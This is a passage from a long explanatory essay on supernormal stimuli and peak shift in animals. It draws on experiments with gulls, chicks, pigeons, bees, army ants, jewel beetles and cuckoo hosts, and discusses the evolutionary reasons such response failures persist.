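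When the squares were red, 35 chicks went to the large one first and 11 to the small ones. When they were yellow, the preference disappeared. Sixteen went to the large square first and 24 to the small ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 22 never left the middle.

Freeland and colleagues then set colour against size.

| Large square | Five small squares | Average share of time near the large square |
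|---|---|---|
| red | red | 67% |
| yellow | yellow | 48% |
| red | yellow | 85% |
| yellow | red | 28% |

The last row shows that most chicks preferred small red squares to a large yellow one, although one sentence in the paper's results describes this as a preference for the large square. Colour mattered more than size, though both had an effect. This is broadly like how herring gulls choose between eggs, where several features count and a good one can make up for a poor one. But the effects of size and colour on the chicks don't simply add up, since size made no clear difference when all the squares were yellow.

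The large square was not supernormal either, because Freeland and colleagues chose it to represent a mother hen, which is much bigger than 11 centimetres. They also cite work by Schulman and colleagues, in which newly hatched chicks responded most to balls 10 to 20 centimetres across, and less to balls of 5 centimetres or of 25 centimetres and more. The chicks' preference for larger objects therefore has an upper limit, which seems to be near the size of a hen.

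A small African fish showed no such limit within the range of sizes tested. *Neolamprologus multifasciatus* lives in empty snail shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020) scanned a shell and printed copies in seven sizes, the largest about 40% longer than the average wild shell. Twenty fish took the size test, usually four times each, and had twenty hours to pick a shell. On average, their preference peaked close to the largest size.

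The printed shells let Bose and colleagues change one dimension at a time, which is hard with natural shells because long ones also have wide openings. The fish cared more about a shell's length than about the width of its opening. Choosing a long shell is reasonable, since it lets a fish retreat further from a predator. The largest printed shell was about as long as the longest of 113 wild shells. Bose and colleagues say that a formal test for supernormal stimuli would need still larger shells.

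At least some gulls, chickens and fish prefer larger objects, and the herring gull experiments showed this preference at sizes furthest beyond what the animal normally encounters. They don't show that birds in general share the preference, or that it continues up to the size of a volleyball. Within the tested range, larger size combined with better colour and markings made the gulls choose a model over a real egg. Fear, an unfamiliar material or the colour red could counteract the preference for size.

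It is less certain that this preference makes a bird lose her young. In four of Noble and Lehrman's tests, laughing gulls had to choose between their own eggs and paler ones from other gulls. They hesitated, sat on the pale eggs, and then rolled their own in beside them. A bird that goes to a strange egg first may therefore still hatch her own. Testing this would require leaving the giant egg in the nest and counting the chicks.

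## Why can a response be strongest to something that does not occur in nature?

Eggs one and a half times the normal length do not occur in nature, so gulls and their ancestors cannot have gained anything by choosing them. The preference for them is therefore probably a by-product of how gulls respond to ordinary eggs. Much of the evidence for this comes from pigeons trained to peck at coloured lights, because the experimenter knows which colours have brought them food.

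### Humps and slopes

A pigeon fed for pecking at a green light of 550 nanometres will also peck at other colours, but less often. A generalization gradient is a curve that shows how strongly an animal responds as a stimulus departs from the familiar one. This pigeon's gradient peaks at 550 nanometres. In 1960, Jenkins and Harrison found a similar peak for sound after rewarding pigeons for responding to a tone of 1,000 hertz but not to silence. Tones far from 1,000 hertz drew no more responses than silence did.

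Responses to loudness follow a different curve. In 1975 Huff, Sherman and Cohn rewarded some rats for responding to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and other rats for the reverse. The first group responded steadily more as the noise got louder, and the second as it got quieter, so both curves rose in the direction away from the unrewarded noise.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed data from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found these two shapes in both learned and inherited responses. The hump appears when changing the stimulus rearranges stimulation across the sense organs but keeps the total constant, as changing its colour roughly does. The slope often appears when the change adds or removes stimulation, and the response to a new stimulus can then be considerably stronger than the response to the familiar one.

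In an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), Ghirlanda and Enquist explained the two shapes by what happens in the receptors, the cells that pick up light or sound. They describe each stimulus by how active it makes each receptor, from 0 to 1. To find the overlap between two stimuli *a* and *b*, they multiply the two activities in each receptor and add up the results:

*a* · *b* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …

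The more a new stimulus overlaps with a rewarded one, the more strongly the animal should respond. Here is an invented example with only two receptors.

| Stimulus | Receptor 1 | Receptor 2 | Overlap with the familiar stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| the familiar one | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| slightly rearranged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| greatly rearranged | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| twice as strong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

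The first three stimuli are equally intense, which in this model means that the squares of their activities have the same sum. No equally intense stimulus can overlap with the familiar one more than the familiar one overlaps with itself, so the curve peaks there. A more intense stimulus can overlap with the familiar one more. Overlap differs in this way from ordinary similarity, since nothing is more similar to a thing than the thing itself.

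A larger egg covers more of the retina and so stimulates more receptors, which may be why gulls treat size rather like brightness. The comparison is rough, because a normal egg also casts a larger image when the gull steps closer. The model is also hard to apply to some simpler stimuli. Animals trained on a tilted line respond less the further the tilt moves from the trained one, but lines at different tilts overlap only near their centre, so the receptors alone can't explain this gradual decline.

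When an animal's response rises as a stimulus becomes more extreme, neither the arithmetic nor the animal's experience would make the response fall beyond the range the animal has met. The psychologist John Staddon based an evolutionary argument on this lack of a limit. But responses do sometimes fall at the extremes. When experimenters trained twelve pigeons to tell two brightnesses apart, all twelve responded most to a light beyond the rewarded one. Six were tested with only three brightnesses further out, and two of those six responded most to the most extreme. The other six were tested over a wider range, and all of them responded less at the far end. A response may therefore seem to rise without limit only because the experimenter tested too narrow a range.

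### Hanson's pigeons

A response to colour can also be strongest to something the animal has never been rewarded for, as Harley Hanson showed in an experiment published in 1959. He gave pigeons food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres. One group saw only that light in training. Four other groups also saw a second light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group, and got no food for pecking at it. Hanson then showed all the birds a range of colours without giving them food and counted their pecks.

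The pigeons that had seen only the rewarded light pecked most at 550 nanometres. Those that had also seen an unrewarded light at 555 or 560 pecked most at about 540, a colour they had never been rewarded for pecking. Psychologists call it a peak shift when the strongest response moves from the rewarded stimulus to one further from the unrewarded stimulus. The closer the unrewarded light was to the rewarded one, the further the peak moved, according to the summary of Hanson's results in *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization* (Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues, 2024).

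Stevenson (1966) found shifts of similar size in pigeons when the unrewarded light was 574 nanometres. The pigeons responded most at 538 and 544 nanometres instead of 550.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had published a theory in 1937 that implied such a result. In his account, rewarding an animal for responding to a stimulus builds up a tendency to respond to that stimulus and, less strongly, to similar ones. Withholding reward builds up a tendency not to respond, which spreads in the same way around the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.

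Suppose the excitatory curve has a height of 1 and is centred on 50, on some scale of colour, and the inhibitory curve has a height of 0.5 and is centred on 40. Both are Gaussian, the usual bell shape, with a standard deviation of 10. The net response to a stimulus *x* is then

*R*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 50)²/200) − 0.5 exp(−(*x* − 40)²/200)

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
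| 40 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 53 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 56 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The strongest response falls near 53. The excitatory curve is almost flat at its top, so moving from 50 to 53 lowers excitation by only 0.04. The inhibitory curve is steep there, so the same move lowers inhibition by 0.09.

An animal with these curves would choose 55 over the rewarded 50, as if it had learned to take whichever stimulus was further along the scale. Psychologists call this transposition. But it would also choose 50 over 60, whereas an animal following that rule would choose 60.

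The sum also predicts that the weakest response falls beyond the unrewarded stimulus, at about 31. This is hard to see in most experiments because the pigeons barely peck at any colour in that region. In 1965 Norman Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nanometres. He then trained them to tell 550 from 560. Averaged over six birds, the response was weakest at a point beyond the unrewarded colour.

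The size of the shift is harder to reproduce. If I move the inhibitory curve from 20 to 30 and then to 40 without changing its height, the peak moves from 50.2 to 51.1 and then to 52.9. But at 45 the peak is at 53.0, and at 49 it is back to 51.0. So subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that a closer unrewarded stimulus causes a larger shift. It reproduces Hanson's result only if inhibition grows as the two lights get harder to tell apart. This is plausible, since a bird needs more inhibition to stop pecking at a light that looks almost like the rewarded one. Doubling the height of the inhibitory curve at 40 would move the peak from 52.9 to 55.4.

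Blough (1961), in *The shape of some wavelength generalization gradients*, found mixed support for the version of this theory that Spence shared with Clark Hull. Pigeons' responses to colour showed peak shift and transposition, as the theory predicts, but it didn't account for some effects of motivation and of withholding food. It also had to assume its bell curves in advance. Subtracting one bell curve from another always gives a response that eventually fades as the stimulus becomes more extreme, so the theory can't predict a response that keeps rising.

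The overlap model can produce both slopes and shifts. In the two-receptor example, suppose the slightly rearranged stimulus goes unrewarded. The familiar stimulus overlaps with itself by 0.25 and with the unrewarded one by 0.24, a difference of 0.01. A new stimulus of the same intensity activates the first receptor at 0.5 and the second not at all. It overlaps with the familiar stimulus by 0.20 and with the unrewarded one by 0.15, a difference of 0.05, so the animal should prefer the new stimulus. This shift follows from how the stimuli activate the receptors, so the modeller doesn't have to choose the shape of a curve.

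### Eggs, beaks and an unrewarded background

To apply this to a wild bird, we have to decide what its unrewarded stimulus is. For egg colour, Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest the ground around the nest. Koehler and Zagarus found that ringed plovers refused plain eggs but preferred eggs with black speckles on white to their own, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. The plovers nest on brownish-grey sand or gravel. A real egg's speckles are darker than this ground and its background colour is lighter, and the black and white model exaggerates both differences.

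This explanation came after the result, but it makes further predictions. If it is right, a plover should prefer its own egg to a plain one the colour of the ground, and prefer that plain egg to a dark one with light speckles. Koehler and Zagarus tried no other contrasts that could show whether it is right.

Zebra finches provide a better case because they learn what each sex looks like from their parents early in life, so we know what they had to tell apart. In a 1995 thesis, D. R. Vos reported that males grew up to prefer females whose beak colour was slightly different from their mother's, and further from their father's than hers was. Spence's theory predicts a shift in this direction.

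When a gull prefers a larger egg, it is much less clear what the unrewarded egg would be. Newly hatched chicks that prefer a large red square to small ones haven't had time to learn that small squares are useless. If peak shift explains their preference, natural selection must have produced it in the way that training does in the laboratory. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat learning and evolution as two ways of acquiring the same kind of response. That may be right, but there is no record of which stimuli the chicks' ancestors had to avoid.

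### When features add up

Heterogeneous summation, the ethologists' rule that the effects of separate features add up, can explain such a response without an unrewarded stimulus. Suppose an ordinary gull's egg scores 10 points, and unusual length adds 2, dense speckling adds 2 and a green background adds 1. If each feature occurs independently in one egg in twenty, only one egg in 8,000 has all three. A gull may never see such an egg. But if it scores each feature separately and adds the scores, a model egg with all three features will get 15 points, more than almost any real egg the gull meets. The gull doesn't need a specific preference for the combination, and selection may never have acted on how gulls respond to it.

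Summation can therefore produce a supernormal egg from features that each occur in nature. It doesn't explain why an egg longer than any real one should draw an even stronger response. That happens only if the response keeps increasing with size. Both effects probably helped the large, green, densely speckled model beat real eggs.

Under strict addition, a feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present, so speckles should strengthen the response to a large egg as much as to a small one. Bumblebees don't always learn this way. AlphaGalileo's *Bumblebees are efficient decision-makers* describes an experiment in which bees learned which of two artificial flowers held nectar. The researchers then swapped the flowers' colours, so bees that had found nectar in a blue star, for example, now faced a yellow star and a blue disc. Most of them went to the blue flower.

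That alone fits addition, since colour might count for more than shape. But when all the flowers were grey, the bees could use shape only if the colours in training had been hard to tell apart. Colours that were easy to tell apart kept them from learning the shape at all. The contributions of colour and shape may still add up once a bee has finished learning, but how much each one counts depends on what other cues the bee could have used.

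### What simple networks prefer

In the 1990s biologists began to study these preferences with artificial neural networks. The simplest kind multiplies each receptor's activity by a weight and adds up the results, and it responds more strongly when the total is larger. Training raises the weights of receptors that the right image activates and lowers the weights of those that the wrong image activates. A new image can get a stronger response than any image in the training set if it activates more of the receptors whose weights were raised and fewer of those whose weights were lowered. If each weight is the receptor's activity for the right image minus its activity for the wrong one, the total is the difference between overlaps that I worked out above.

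In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used small neural networks to explain extravagant ornaments such as long tails. They selected networks that could recognise crude images of a bird, and found that some responded more strongly to exaggerated versions they had never been shown. If females recognise males in a similar way, males with longer tails could gain mates even when tail length is unrelated to health. Enquist and Arak called such biases hidden preferences, because they have no effect until a male with the preferred trait appears.

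Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected that networks this small may differ in important ways from the recognition systems of real animals. They argued that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. They did not object to larger networks that reproduce known properties of vision.

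In *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, Bullock and Cliff rebuilt a related model that Enquist and Arak had published in 1994, in which coloured patterns evolved together with the networks that had to recognise them. The patterns became symmetrical, which Enquist and Arak thought helped because a symmetrical pattern looks the same from several angles. But they showed their networks each pattern at only four orientations, 90 degrees apart. When Bullock and Cliff used sixteen orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, the patterns turned into nearly uniform patches of bright colour. Even patterns that started out symmetrical lost their complex designs.

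So the hidden preference for symmetry came mostly from the four orientations. This doesn't refute the 1993 result about exaggeration, which has a different cause, but it is a good reason not to conclude that a preference is inevitable just because one small network has it.

Part of the first objection has since weakened. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *How training and testing histories affect generalization* shows that a simple network can reproduce how peak shift changes when animals learn with hardly any errors and when they are tested without reward. The network was not built to imitate those findings, so they are a fairer test of it than peak shift itself, which almost any of these models can produce.

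### Bees, people and the averages

In their 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift, which psychologists mostly study in trained animals, and the supernormal responses that ethologists study. Both can come from interference between things the animal should respond to and things it should not. On this view, the pigeon's preference for 540 nanometres and the plover's preference for black and white eggs are examples of the same effect. The gradients look alike, but different processes can produce curves of the same shape, so we need experiments that change the process as well as the stimulus.

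Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, tested bumblebees on six colours running from green to blue, labelled A to F. In the first experiment, C held sugar water and F held plain water. The bees then chose among all six colours with no reward. They visited B, on the far side of C from F, about as often as C, which is a weak peak shift. Bees in a second experiment learned only that C was rewarded, and showed no shift. Spence's theory and the overlap model both predict this lack of a shift, because both require an unrewarded colour for the preference to move away from.

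The third experiment fits Hanson less well. The rewarded colour was now D, one step closer to F, so the shift should have grown, but it disappeared. Strang and Muth suggest that the harder task narrowed both curves until they hardly overlapped. My example is consistent with this, since halving the standard deviation from 10 to 5 cuts the shift from 2.9 to about 0.6. But if the theory can explain both a larger and a smaller shift, neither result is strong evidence for it without an independent measure of the curves' width.

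People's responses often don't peak and then drop. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) taught students to tell two artists' pictures apart by the colour or size of the circles in them. When a rule such as "this artist's circles are bluer" worked throughout the test, students were most accurate with the most extreme pictures. When the rule was useful on only half the trials, accuracy peaked just beyond the training pictures and then dropped, though the evidence for the drop was weak.

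The students also rated how typical each picture was of the artist. Their ratings fell as the pictures became more extreme, even in the group whose accuracy kept rising. They could tell the extreme pictures from familiar ones, so similarity can't explain their answers. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found people switching during a test from a shifted peak to a steady rise once they had worked out the rule.

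Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict an imaginary electric shock from colours between green and blue. The colour that signalled no shock was two, four or six steps away from the one that signalled a shock. Of the 157 people in the analysis, 69 seemed to follow a rule about which way the colour changed, 69 went by similarity, and 19 seemed to be guessing. They found less peak shift when the colours were closer together, the opposite of what Hanson found in pigeons. Among those who went by similarity, the estimated peak was about half a step beyond the shock colour when the two colours were six steps apart, and about a quarter of a step short of it when they were two steps apart.

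Averaging across people can also produce a peak shift that no individual shows. Suppose one person's expectation of a shock is 80% at the trained colour, 70% one step beyond it and 30% four steps beyond it, while another person's is 70, 85 and 95% at the same points. The first person's expectation peaks at the trained colour, and the second's keeps rising. Their averages are 75, 77.5 and 62.5%, which looks like a peak shift because the highest value is one step beyond the trained colour.

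Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed an experiment that would distinguish their model from Spence's more clearly. The experimenter would reward a pigeon when the left of two white lamps is at 60 and the right at 40, but not when the left is at 40 and the right at 60, and then test it with the left at 80 and the right at 20. The total brightness is the same each time, but their model predicts that the response will keep rising as the lamps become more unequal, while Spence's bell curves predict that it will eventually fall. The experimenter would need to plot each bird's curve separately, in case some rise and others fall.

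The same precaution might help to explain the herring gulls' weaker preference for eggs of normal size, which the Groningen group attributed to fear. That preference could also appear if most gulls favoured the largest egg on offer and a minority favoured the familiar one. Only the records of individual birds could show which explanation was right.

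## Why has natural selection left these failures in place?

Gulls still prefer giant eggs. If this preference made them lose chicks, gulls without it would raise more young, and the preference should become rarer over the generations. It may persist because the failure is so rare that a safeguard would do more harm than good, or because selection acts only against errors in one direction. The weakness may also come with abilities whose benefits far outweigh its harm. These explanations can all be true at once, though each fits some of the animals better than others.

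### The price of a safeguard

Suppose a trap catches an animal on one day in 2,000, and the animal loses five days' food each time. On average it loses 5/2,000, or 0.25%, of its daily food, so even a perfect safeguard can't save more than that. If the animal forages for ten hours a day, a safeguard that takes up more than a minute and a half of that time leaves it with less food than having no safeguard.

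A safeguard can also wrongly interrupt useful behaviour. If this happens on one day in 100, and the animal loses a quarter of a day's food each time, these false alarms alone reduce its food intake by 0.25% and cancel the safeguard's whole benefit.

But a rare failure can still do a lot of harm. If the same trap kills an animal that would otherwise have lived another 200 days, and we count each lost day as a day's food, the average loss is 10% of daily intake, forty times as much. Even a tiny benefit can be enough for a safeguard to spread if it has no drawbacks. A standard result in population genetics is that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole of a large population instead of dying out by accident. If 0.25% more food means 0.25% more offspring, that chance is about one in 200, and the mutation may turn up many times. So rarity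 explains a lasting failure only if protection against it has a drawback.

Researchers can check this with cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, because cuckoo numbers change. On Wicken Fen in eastern England, the number of female cuckoos fell drastically between the 1980s and 2012, while the number of reed warblers, their hosts, stayed about the same. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that 96% of the warblers mobbed cuckoos in the 1980s and fewer than half did in 2012. When experimenters put model eggs that looked unlike the warblers' own into the nests, the warblers rejected 73.8% in the 1980s but only 18.6% in 2012.

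The warblers therefore defended themselves less as the danger fell, as the rarity explanation predicts. But their genes need not have changed, because individual birds could adjust to the risk. In 1985 and 1986, warblers that had just seen a model cuckoo at the nest were more likely to reject even eggs that resembled their own. That sort of safeguard does a bird little harm overall, because most of the harm arises only when there are cuckoos about.

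One risk of rejecting eggs is throwing out the wrong one. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* found that birds of a related species rejected most badly matching eggs, even before laying any of their own, but accepted every egg from another bird of the same species. One explanation the paper considers is that a bird in doubt loses more by rejecting its own egg than by accepting a cuckoo's.

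Whether a warbler should throw out a doubtful egg depends on how likely it is to be a cuckoo's. Suppose she loses one chick if she throws out her own egg and four if she keeps a cuckoo's. If the chance that the egg is a cuckoo's is one in ten, she loses 0.9 chicks on average by throwing it out and 0.4 by keeping it, so she should keep it. She should throw it out only when the chance is above one in five. A warbler that follows the best policy will therefore sometimes raise a cuckoo.

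The same reasoning may apply to the digger wasp. On flat ground her cricket seldom moves while she is inside the nest, and a rule to skip the inspection would sometimes let her seal in a parasite. On steep sand, where prey often slides away, repeating the inspection wastes more of her time and effort. If the repetition persists because prey seldom moves, wasps from populations that nest on slopes should drop the extra visit sooner than wasps of the same species from flat ground. Teschner's wasp number 91, which changed her grip after her caterpillar had slid away six times, nested on a slope, but one wasp is too few to test the prediction.

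### No penalty for too large

The rarity of giant eggs could explain why a gull tolerates one, but not why she prefers it. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that selection acts more strongly against a preference for objects that are too small than against one for objects that are too large. A gull attracted to objects smaller than an egg might waste her time on pebbles. But if no egg in the colony is twice the normal length, a gull that would like one loses nothing, so her preference can keep rising with size.

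Suppose some gulls choose the larger of two objects and others choose whichever is closer to 7 centimetres long, about the length of a herring gull's egg. Given a 4-centimetre pebble and a normal egg, both kinds choose the egg. They choose differently between a normal egg and one 14 centimetres long, but gulls meet eggs that long only in experiments, so in the wild both kinds will raise about the same number of chicks.

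Staddon's argument explains why selection allows the preference, but not where it comes from. If size above the normal range makes no difference, the gull's response could just as well level off there. Something else must make it keep rising with size. The cause could lie in the senses, such as a larger egg stimulating more receptors in the eye, or in learning, such as a shift away from small objects that were never worth retrieving.

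It also implies that the preference should have an upper limit wherever oversized things occur and do harm. Newly hatched chickens fit this prediction. They respond less to a 25-centimetre ball than to one nearer the size of a hen, and some large moving things would eat them. But they might respond less simply because the larger ball no longer resembles a hen. A better test would compare birds that often find a parasite's larger egg in the nest with close relatives that never do. Only the first group should have evolved an upper limit.

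Army ants are harmed more often by following a trail too loosely than by following it too closely. An ant that follows too loosely gets separated from the raid on an ordinary day, while one that follows too closely suffers only if the trail happens to loop back on itself.

### The army ant's bargain

The evolutionary biologist Frédéric Delsuc made a broader version of this point in *Army Ants Trapped by Evolution* (2003), treating the ant mill as a by-product of the whole army ant way of life. Biologists call this the army ant syndrome, and it has three main parts: the ants always forage in groups, the colony often moves its nest, and the queens are wingless and highly specialised. Borowiec (2019), in *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics*, notes that no known army ant species lacks any of them.

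The traits of army ants depend on each other. The queen has no wings and can't fly off to start a colony alone, so a colony reproduces by splitting in two, and each half needs a large workforce. Large colonies use up the prey around them and have to move on. Most other ants send out scouts to find food, but army ants send up to several hundred thousand workers at once, and each has to keep to the trail. A worker that often left the trail to look around might escape a mill, but it would be less useful in a raid.

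Losing a few workers also does little harm to a colony. Workers leave no young of their own, so selection acts on the mill mainly through the damage it does to the colony. If 100 ants die in a mill and the colony has 200,000 foragers, it loses 0.05% of them. A mill that caught most of a colony would do much more harm, but the best-known one, Beebe's, formed after people had poisoned three-quarters of the ants.

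Delsuc drew on a 2003 study by the entomologist Seán Brady, who concluded that all army ants came from one ancestor and had kept the syndrome ever since. Brady, Fisher and colleagues later compared eleven genes in *The rise of army ants and their relatives* (2014) and found only weak support for a single origin. Borowiec then compared 2,166 stretches of DNA from about 155 species of army ants and their relatives. His more reliable analyses support two separate origins, one in the Old World and one in the Americas.

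He estimates that the last common ancestor of the Old World army ants lived about 58 million years ago (with a range of 41 to 79 million) and that of the American ones about 28 million years ago (20 to 37 million). Even by the lowest of these figures, the syndrome has had 20 million years to disappear, and as far as anyone knows, no lineage has lost it.

The same unusual combination evolved twice and lasted both times, which is better evidence of the syndrome's value than a single origin would be. But its persistence doesn't prove that the ants are trapped, because a way of life can also last by continuing to work better than the alternatives. Army ants have also changed how they raid while keeping the syndrome. Borowiec dates the conspicuous above-ground hunting of *Eciton*, the group to which Beebe's ants belonged, to the last five or six million years.

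Large colonies may have produced mass raids without much change in the individual ant. Rockefeller University's *When ant colonies get bigger, new foraging behavior emerges* describes experiments on clonal raider ants, which are related to army ants but raid in groups led by scouts. As the researchers enlarged the laboratory colonies, the raids gradually became more like the mass raids of army ants. The researchers concluded that mass raiding probably evolved from scout-led raiding as colonies grew over tens of millions of years.

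If they are right, the tendency to mill may also have increased as colonies grew. Researchers could test this by putting large and small groups of clonal raider ants on circular trails. If only the large groups kept circling, that would support Delsuc's account more directly than the age of the syndrome does, because it would link milling to a part of the syndrome.

### Beer bottles and wet-looking roads

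A failure can stay rare for a million years and then become common within a few decades when people change an animal's environment. Biologists call the result an evolutionary trap if a cue that was once reliable now leads the animal to a harmful choice. In the most severe traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), the worst option carries the cues that used to mark the best one, so animals may prefer it.

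The best-known victim is an Australian jewel beetle. *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, by Crew, describes it as glossy, golden brown and about 4 centimetres long, with males that fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed a male gripping a discarded beer bottle near Dongara in Western Australia. The bottle was a "stubbie", squat and golden brown, with rows of small bumps near the base that looked like the dimples on a female.

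KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that Gwynne and Rentz found three more stubbies, two with males on top, and then laid four bottles out in the open. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted them in all. None left until the men removed it, and one stayed on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles were long dry, and the beetles didn't gather at the open end, so beer wasn't the attraction.

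This shows that the bottles attracted and held males. It doesn't show that males prefer bottles to females, because nobody offered the beetles a choice. It also doesn't show which feature of the bottle mattered. Putting out smooth brown bottles and bumpy green ones beside the stubbies would have helped to separate the effects of colour and texture.

KUNC also reports, without figures, that the bottles discernibly affected the beetle population, and that the beetles recovered after brewers learned of the problem and removed the bumps. Six males on four bottles is good evidence of a trap but weak evidence of an effect on the population, because the number of young depends mostly on how many females mate. If a tenth of the males spent the season on bottles and the rest still found every female, the next generation might be as large as before. But the trapped males would leave no descendants,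 so selection against the mistake could be strong even if the population did not shrink.

The loss is more direct for insects that lay their eggs in the wrong place. Water reflects polarised light, in which the waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and some aquatic insects use it to find streams. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes that roads and buildings can polarise light more strongly than streams do. Insects lay their eggs there, and the eggs die. If the insects respond more strongly to more polarised light, these surfaces are supernormal stimuli.

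Environmental conditions can also mislead animals. Lake sturgeon start to spawn in response to temperature and the lunar cycle. Their spawning dates have changed in recent decades as the climate has changed, and *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* links these changes to conditions in which fewer larvae survive predators.

Whether a trap threatens a whole population depends on how fast the animals can adapt and how their environment has changed. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, point out that a population may die out if it falls below a critical size before it has adapted. In the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012), a trap is more likely to lead to extinction if an existing habitat gets worse than if people add a new, misleading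 one. One likely reason is that adding a bad habitat leaves the good one available to any animal that still chooses it. The model also shows considerable potential for rapid evolution to save a population.

Moths in lit-up towns may be an example of such evolution. Flying to lamps distracts them from finding mates and exposes them to predators, and urban populations of the spindle ermine moth are reported to have evolved a weaker attraction to light. *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* (Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues, 2024) found that this change went together with a change in the moths' wings. Perhaps urban moths reach fewer lamps partly because they fly less. If so, they may also have more trouble finding food plants and mates, and in dark countryside flying less would bring little benefit to make up for this.

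### A cuckoo's voice

Brood parasites, unlike lamps and bottles, get better at deceiving animals. They leave their young for others to raise, and those young do best when they get the most care from their foster parents. A common cuckoo chick removes the host's eggs or chicks from the nest and then begs alone. Experiments found that its calls stimulate reed warblers as strongly as the calls of a whole brood of warbler chicks.

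Such calls also work on birds that are not a parasite's usual hosts. When experimenters played the begging calls of the shiny cowbird, another brood parasite, house wrens brought more food, and so did great tits, which are not among the cowbird's hosts. This suggested that parasites' calls might be a supernormal stimulus for birds in general.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected the same from barn swallows, whose nests cuckoos seldom use. In their study area in north-eastern China, cuckoos laid in 62 of 373 nests of the Oriental reed warbler, the cuckoos' main host. An earlier survey of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoos, though the team later saw one case a year nearby.

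The researchers fixed a loudspeaker within 30 centimetres of each swallow nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. The loudspeaker was silent or played the calls of swallow chicks or of cuckoo chicks from warbler nests. In 2023 the researchers added the calls of a cuckoo chick that swallows had raised. Over three breeding seasons they filmed the silent hour at 93 nests and played swallow chicks at 88, warbler-raised cuckoos at 90 and the swallow-raised cuckoo at 45.

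The result was the opposite of their prediction. Males brought food less often when they heard either kind of cuckoo than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing. Females brought less when they heard cuckoos from warbler nests, but the calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo made no clear difference.

The recordings differed in loudness. At 2.5 metres, the swallow chicks averaged about 66 decibels, the warbler-raised cuckoos 62 and the swallow-raised cuckoo 59. This might explain why cuckoo calls did worse than swallow calls, but it is unlikely to explain why they did worse than silence. The silent hour always came first, so time or disturbance could have affected the comparison with silence, although the statistical analysis allowed for the order. The evidence on the swallow-raised cuckoo is also thin, because it all comes from one chick, which the team recorded on a mobile phone.

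Each nest also held a brood of swallow chicks throughout the experiment. A real cuckoo would be alone, so the parents would hear its calls without seeing their own chicks. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much swallows would feed a cuckoo they were raising, and cuckoos raised by swallows do sometimes survive to leave the nest. The strange noise beside the nest might also have made the parents wary. Playing an equally unfamiliar sound that wasn't a begging call would help test this.

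Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that an exaggerated call works on any parent. A cuckoo's call may be supernormal to reed warblers but not to swallows, because cuckoos have evolved to beg from reed warblers.

When cuckoos are common, hosts can also evolve good defences. African cuckoo eggs match the range of fork-tailed drongo eggs almost perfectly. But each female drongo lays eggs with her own colour and pattern, and a cuckoo can't choose a nest to suit its egg. In simulations, *When perfection isn't enough* found that drongos should reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. If all drongos laid eggs that looked alike, they would reject only 35.9%.

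Other hosts do much worse. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* gives an average of about 33% for great reed warblers and real cuckoo eggs. A costly failure can persist even when it is common, because as hosts get better at spotting cuckoo eggs, cuckoos whose eggs are harder to spot gain an advantage.

### Sweets, television and war

People also make supernormal stimuli for each other, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues in *Supernormal Stimuli*. She says human instincts for food, sex and defending territory developed for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, when the things they drew us to were rare and necessary. Sugary drinks, chips, pornography, huge-eyed stuffed toys and speeches about menacing enemies now trigger these instincts more strongly than the real things did. She blames such stimuli for much of today's obesity, for addiction to television and video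 games, and for the extraordinary violence of the last century's wars.

The general idea is reasonable, and Staddon's argument gives it a mechanism. If our ancestors often went short of sugar and fat but seldom had too much, selection would have favoured a taste for more of both, with little pressure to limit it. But Barrett's evidence in that article comes from experiments on birds, butterflies and fish, with no measurements of people. The experiments show that instincts can respond to exaggeration, but not that a particular human habit works that way, and a war involves far more than a response to a single cue.

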